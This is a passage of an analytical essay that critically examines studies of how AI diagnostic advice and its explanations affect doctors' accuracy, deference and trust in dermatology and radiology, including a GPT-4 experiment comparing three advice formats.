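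The benefit is less certain than it looks, because I calculate a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference between the two correlations. This assumes that the first is based on about 26 physicians and the second on about 96, as the published p-values imply.

Judging from the numbers, the analysis also seems to have used one data point per physician. If so, it shows that the more accurate physicians were more confident, but not that any of them could tell which of her own answers were right. Suppose one physician gets six cases right and another gets two, and on every case the first is 80% confident and the second is 50% confident. The more accurate physician is also more confident, but a patient of either one can't use her confidence to judge whether she has diagnosed his rash correctly.

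### Seeing the AI's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. To test for it, the researchers had some participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the photograph and the AI's answer together, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the AI's answer hidden.

Whether participants saw the AI's answer first made no significant difference to their final accuracy, which differed by 0.5 points among laypeople and 2.0 among physicians. Among those who saw it first, accuracy hardly changed after the answer disappeared. This fits anchoring, but they may have remembered the advice and still thought it was good.

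Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI first raised the proportion of deferential laypeople by about 8 percentage points. Among physicians with written explanations, the proportion rose by 19 points, or 12 after adjustment for differences between participants. None of these increases was significant after adjustment. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians who saw the AI first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it", a stronger claim than the preprint's figures support.

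This measure of deference is also unsuitable for such a hard task. A physician who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two given cases wrong, so she would probably still count as deferential.

The same problem affects two other findings. Deferential laypeople were less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8% against 72.5%), which could mean that weaker participants rely on it more. But they were also more likely to get the difficult cases wrong on their own. When 320 medical students did the physicians' task, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher than among physicians (p = 0.037). The students may have relied on the AI more, or they may just have known less about skin disease.

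Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This is a reasonable precaution because it takes little effort. Their results are weak evidence that it reduces deference to the AI, particularly with written explanations, but a convincing test would need many more cases in which the AI is wrong and the doctor would have been right.

### Trust in familiar reasons

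Doctors may also prefer explanations that give the reasons they would have given themselves. This is a particular concern with *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), because its system was designed to explain itself as a dermatologist would. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that these explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the AI. They do not seem to have improved accuracy, since Xu and colleagues cite the study as an earlier case in which the type of explanation made no significant difference to diagnostic performance.

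*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later eye-tracking study of this kind of system, did find an improvement. Its 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images and were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with the explanations than with a standard AI, which is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. A study could easily miss an effect that small, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. But a hospital can infer very little from an increase in trust about whether accuracy will improve, or by how much.

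A paper by other researchers, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, nevertheless describes the higher trust and confidence among the 116 clinicians in the 2024 study as promoting the system's future use in care.

If doctors trust an AI more when its reasons overlap with their own, they will give it higher trust ratings when it agrees with them, even if the doctor and the AI are both wrong. In this invented example, a dermatologist and an AI each classify 100 lesions as melanoma or nevus. When they reach the same diagnosis, they also give similar reasons, and she rates her trust in the AI as 8 out of 10. When they disagree, she rates it as 5.

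| Who is right | Lesions | Do the AI's reasons match hers? | Her trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | Yes | 8 |
| Only the dermatologist | 10 | No | 5 |
| Only the AI | 15 | No | 5 |
| Neither | 10 | Yes | 8 |

Her average trust rating is higher when the AI is right (7.4) than when it is wrong (6.5), but only because she is usually right herself. Among the 25 lesions she gets wrong, she gives the AI an 8 when it repeats her mistake and a 5 when it could have corrected her, so her ratings are most misleading when she needs help.

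The interviews by Rahman and colleagues and the chest X-ray ratings collected by Kayser and colleagues suggest that doctors rate explanations this way. Researchers could measure the effect directly by asking doctors for their own diagnosis and reasons before showing them the AI's, then analysing the trust ratings separately for the cases the doctors got wrong.

Rewarding familiar reasons could also hide a model's faults, as with the letter N at Northside. If a skin cancer model relied on the ruler that doctors place next to suspicious moles, an explanation limited to the terms dermatologists use to describe skin could not include the ruler.

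## Radiology diagnosis with a language model: perceived helpfulness against accuracy

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of presenting radiologists with advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The radiologists were most accurate when the advice included a step-by-step rationale, but they rated the three formats as similarly helpful. The accuracy result differs from that for physicians diagnosing skin disease, who gained least from written explanations.

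### Three formats for the same cases

The 101 US radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients online, using published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge. A case consisted of about 55 words of description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis. Random assignment put each of them in one group for all 20 cases:

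- **No AI** (24 radiologists)
- **Bare diagnosis** (24): GPT-4's answer when simply told to diagnose the patient
- **List** (30): five possible diagnoses, with the most likely first and a short reason for each
- **Step-by-step rationale** (23): one diagnosis and a chain of thought leading to it

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. The rationale contained a point-by-point analysis of her history and scans that led to this diagnosis. The list had metastatic carcinoma first and didn't include melanoma.

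The bare diagnosis could include some explanation. For this patient, it briefly mentioned the findings that pointed to cancer. It averaged 63 words, against 189 for the rationale, so the experiment compared a long explanation with little or no explanation.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale against no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 | 0.001 |
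| Bare diagnosis against no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 0.150 |
| List against no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 0.446 |
| Rationale against bare diagnosis | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 | 0.040 |
| Rationale against list | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 | 0.004 |

The 7.2-point difference comes closest to measuring how useful the rationale actually was, but it is the least certain of the rationale's three advantages. It would not be significant after a strict correction for the three possible comparisons between formats.

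According to the article, the rationale's lead over the other two formats also lost significance after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills, at 7.0 points over the bare diagnosis and 3.9 over the list. I suspect these figures are mislabelled, because the article's previous sentence gives the same 7.0 as a comparison with the control group. They look like the leads of the bare diagnosis and the list over no AI, in which case the rationale's adjusted lead would be about 8 points over the bare diagnosis and 11 over the list.

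The article's dates are also doubtful. It places the experiment in late November 2025, but the same results had appeared that March in a preprint by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025), *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*. The radiologists probably took part in 2024.

### Similar ratings from separate groups

In a survey after the last case, the radiologists rated how helpful the AI's support was. The article's main text says only that these ratings were similar across the three AI groups. The average ratings and the wording of the question are in the supplement. Spitzer and colleagues infer that the benefits of the advice seem unrelated to subjective factors or preferences.

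Groups of 23 to 30 people can give similar average ratings even when opinions differ between the groups. If the radiologists used a five-point scale and their answers had a standard deviation of 1, the averages for the rationale and the bare diagnosis would have to differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

Still, the result is a warning for a hospital that tries one format in each department and buys the one with the highest average rating. These ratings would have given it no good reason to choose the rationale, which had the highest accuracy.

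But each radiologist saw only one format, so none could compare the two. A radiologist who received bare diagnoses might compare them with working alone and give them a 4, while another might give her rationales the same score after comparing them with a good colleague's explanations. If both had seen both formats, they might have agreed that the rationales were much better.

Ratings from separate groups can put things in the wrong order. In a well-known experiment by Birnbaum, one group rated the size of the number 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, another group rated 221, and 9 got the higher average. The usual explanation is that people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, instead attribute the result to the response scale and the instructions.

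If everyone sees every format, practice and memories of an earlier format can affect later answers. But Greenwald (1976) pointed out in *Within-Subjects Designs* that using separate groups doesn't avoid the influence of context, since seeing only one treatment is also a context. In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, participants used all four versions of the AI, and 79% ranked a version with text first.

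Equal averages also don't show whether an individual radiologist's rating is informative. In this invented example, each format has four radiologists, who rate its helpfulness 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Helpfulness rating | Accuracy with bare diagnosis | Accuracy with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% |
| Average: 3.5 | 67.5% | 75% |

Radiologists gave both formats an average rating of 3.5, so the averages don't indicate that the rationale is better. Within each group, though, the radiologists who gave higher ratings were more accurate.

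Spitzer and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check whether the real ratings follow this pattern. The answer would be hard to interpret, because a very good radiologist may not need the AI, and so may be accurate with any format and still find it unhelpful. The radiologists with AI used it for every case, so nobody knows how much any one of them improved. A study could solve this by giving each radiologist some cases without AI and some with each format, and asking for a rating after every case. Spitzer and colleagues recommend this kind of design for future work, though they don't mention the ratings.

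### Whether the rationale helped radiologists catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues think the rationale worked because it helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's mistakes. They tested this by calculating how often each group's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the group that saw the list, a diagnosis counted as a match if it was GPT-4's first choice.

| GPT-4's output | Followed with rationale | Followed with bare diagnosis | Followed with list |
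|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation correct | 90.8% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| Diagnosis correct, explanation wrong | 94.0% | 81.2% | 75.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation correct | No cases | 25.0% | 63.3% |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.4% | 30.6% | 80.0% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the rationale followed the diagnosis about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone. The rationale seems to protect against errors only when compared with the list. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a news article from the institution of several of the researchers, warns that short answers can foster misplaced confidence. These figures don't support that, because the radiologists given short answers rejected most of the wrong ones.

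These results also don't prove that the rationale was useless for catching errors. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases with the rationale and in five with the bare diagnosis, so the 30.4% comes from only 92 answers. The two groups' figures were 30.4% and 30.6%, but the true difference could easily be 14 points in either direction. That range doesn't account for the two groups seeing wrong advice on different cases.

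The same table shows that at least 5 points of the rationale's 7.2-point advantage came from cases GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. With the rationale, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases and radiologists followed at least 90.8% of those diagnoses, which contributed at least 72.6 points to their accuracy. With the bare diagnosis, GPT-4 was right in 75% of cases and radiologists followed at most 90.1% of those diagnoses, which contributed at most 67.6 points. When I convert the published percentages back into whole numbers of answers, the contributions are 73.9 and 66.7 points, which would account for the whole difference.

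Part of this gain comes from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis out of 20 right when asked to reason in steps. If radiologists follow 90% of correct advice, one extra correct answer can add up to 4.5 percentage points to their accuracy. A hospital could get this part of the gain by asking GPT-4 for the steps but showing doctors only the diagnosis. The rest seems to come from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more readily when they see the rationale.

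GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists who used it. Radiologists who caught most of its errors while still accepting its correct answers would have been more accurate than GPT-4 alone.

A lack of reasons doesn't explain the list's poor result, since the list averaged 209 words and commented on every option. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses make doctors feel that the possibilities are covered, so they stop looking for others. That could have happened with the woman whose melanoma was missing from the list. But the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of these the correct diagnosis was second, so the radiologists didn't need to look beyond the list to find it.

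A newer study suggests that good rationales can make errors harder to catch. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. When a rationale had a higher quality score, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura for a synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. More expert readers accepted fewer incorrect suggestions. As in the dermatology experiment, the researchers did not assign explanation quality at random, but a quality score that rises with acceptance of both correct and incorrect suggestions is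 a poor guide to usefulness.

### Adjusting for the quality of the advice

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. One analysis used a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The rationale still did better than the bare diagnosis (coefficient 0.504, p = 0.016) and the list (1.014, p < 0.001). A coefficient of 0.504 multiplies the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.66. A radiologist who would be right 70% of the time with the bare diagnosis would be right about 79% of the time with the rationale.

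This is the best evidence in the article that the format itself mattered, but the adjustment is imperfect. It accounts for how often the advice was wrong, but may not account for which patients it was wrong about. Wrong advice does more harm on an easy case than on one the radiologist would have missed anyway.

Adjusting for the explanation's correctness is also a problem because a long rationale has more room for mistakes. The published percentages are consistent with an incorrect explanation for 8 of the 16 correct diagnoses with the rationale, compared with 2 of 15 with the bare diagnosis. The regression may therefore have overstated the rationale's benefit by adjusting for errors that the format itself introduced.

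In a stricter analysis, the researchers kept only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats, or incorrect in all three. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with the rationale and 95.8% with the list. The rationale had no significant advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues object that this analysis leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference. They are right, and the percentages are consistent with only eight cases. Accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all eight, so the analysis can't test whether anyone caught errors. But the excluded cases are also those where some groups received better advice than others. When the quality of the advice was equal, the list did as well as the rationale.

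A third analysis adjusted for text length and the time radiologists took, which reduced the rationale's lead over the bare diagnosis to 2.5 points. Adjusting for length may be too strict, because length is part of what makes a rationale different from a bare diagnosis.

The result would have been much clearer if another group of radiologists had seen the diagnosis from the step-by-step prompt without its rationale. Any difference between them and the rationale group would then have come from the text, since both would have had the same diagnosis for every patient. Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment avoided this problem by using the same classifier for all its versions.

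### Checking an answer without knowing how the model reached it

A rationale need not be faithful to help doctors. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be unfaithful, which makes them of little help in verifying a model's reasoning. The same problem appeared in the tests on exam questions. But a radiologist mainly needs to verify the diagnosis, and she can often do that without knowing how the model reached it.

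One of the study's patients had superior mesenteric artery syndrome, in which two arteries squeeze the first part of the bowel. Suppose a rationale prompts a radiologist to look for the narrowing between those arteries. If she finds it on the scan, she has better grounds for the diagnosis, even if GPT-4 relied on the patient's weight loss and never used the image.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) bases a general theory on this idea. According to the theory, explanations are useful only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer, and an account of the AI's reasoning is not enough. Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, makes a similar point in LMU University Hospital's article: "A good AI answer is not just correct, but verifiable."

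The rationale for the woman with the eye melanoma includes a point headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description gives no laboratory result. It says only that surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. A radiologist could see that nothing had been confirmed by comparing the two texts, but might become more confident for no good reason if she only skimmed the headings.

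Checking the stated facts is not always enough, because a finding may be present and still fit several diseases, as with the lopsided but benign mole. The rationale may also leave out the finding that counts against its diagnosis. Fok argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method. This would help account for how often explanations fail to make people and AI more accurate together than either is alone.

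Faithfulness still matters for deciding whether to trust the model with other patients. The Image Challenge cases were public, so GPT-4 might have learned some of the answers in training. Spitzer and colleagues tested for this by cutting the case descriptions short and asking GPT-4 to continue them. The continuations were little like the originals, which suggests that GPT-4 had not memorised the text, but it could still have associated a blind eye and liver masses with the published answer. If so, a faithful explanation would include that association. This would not help the radiologist check this woman's scan, but the hospital could learn from it that GPT-4 might do worse on unpublished cases.
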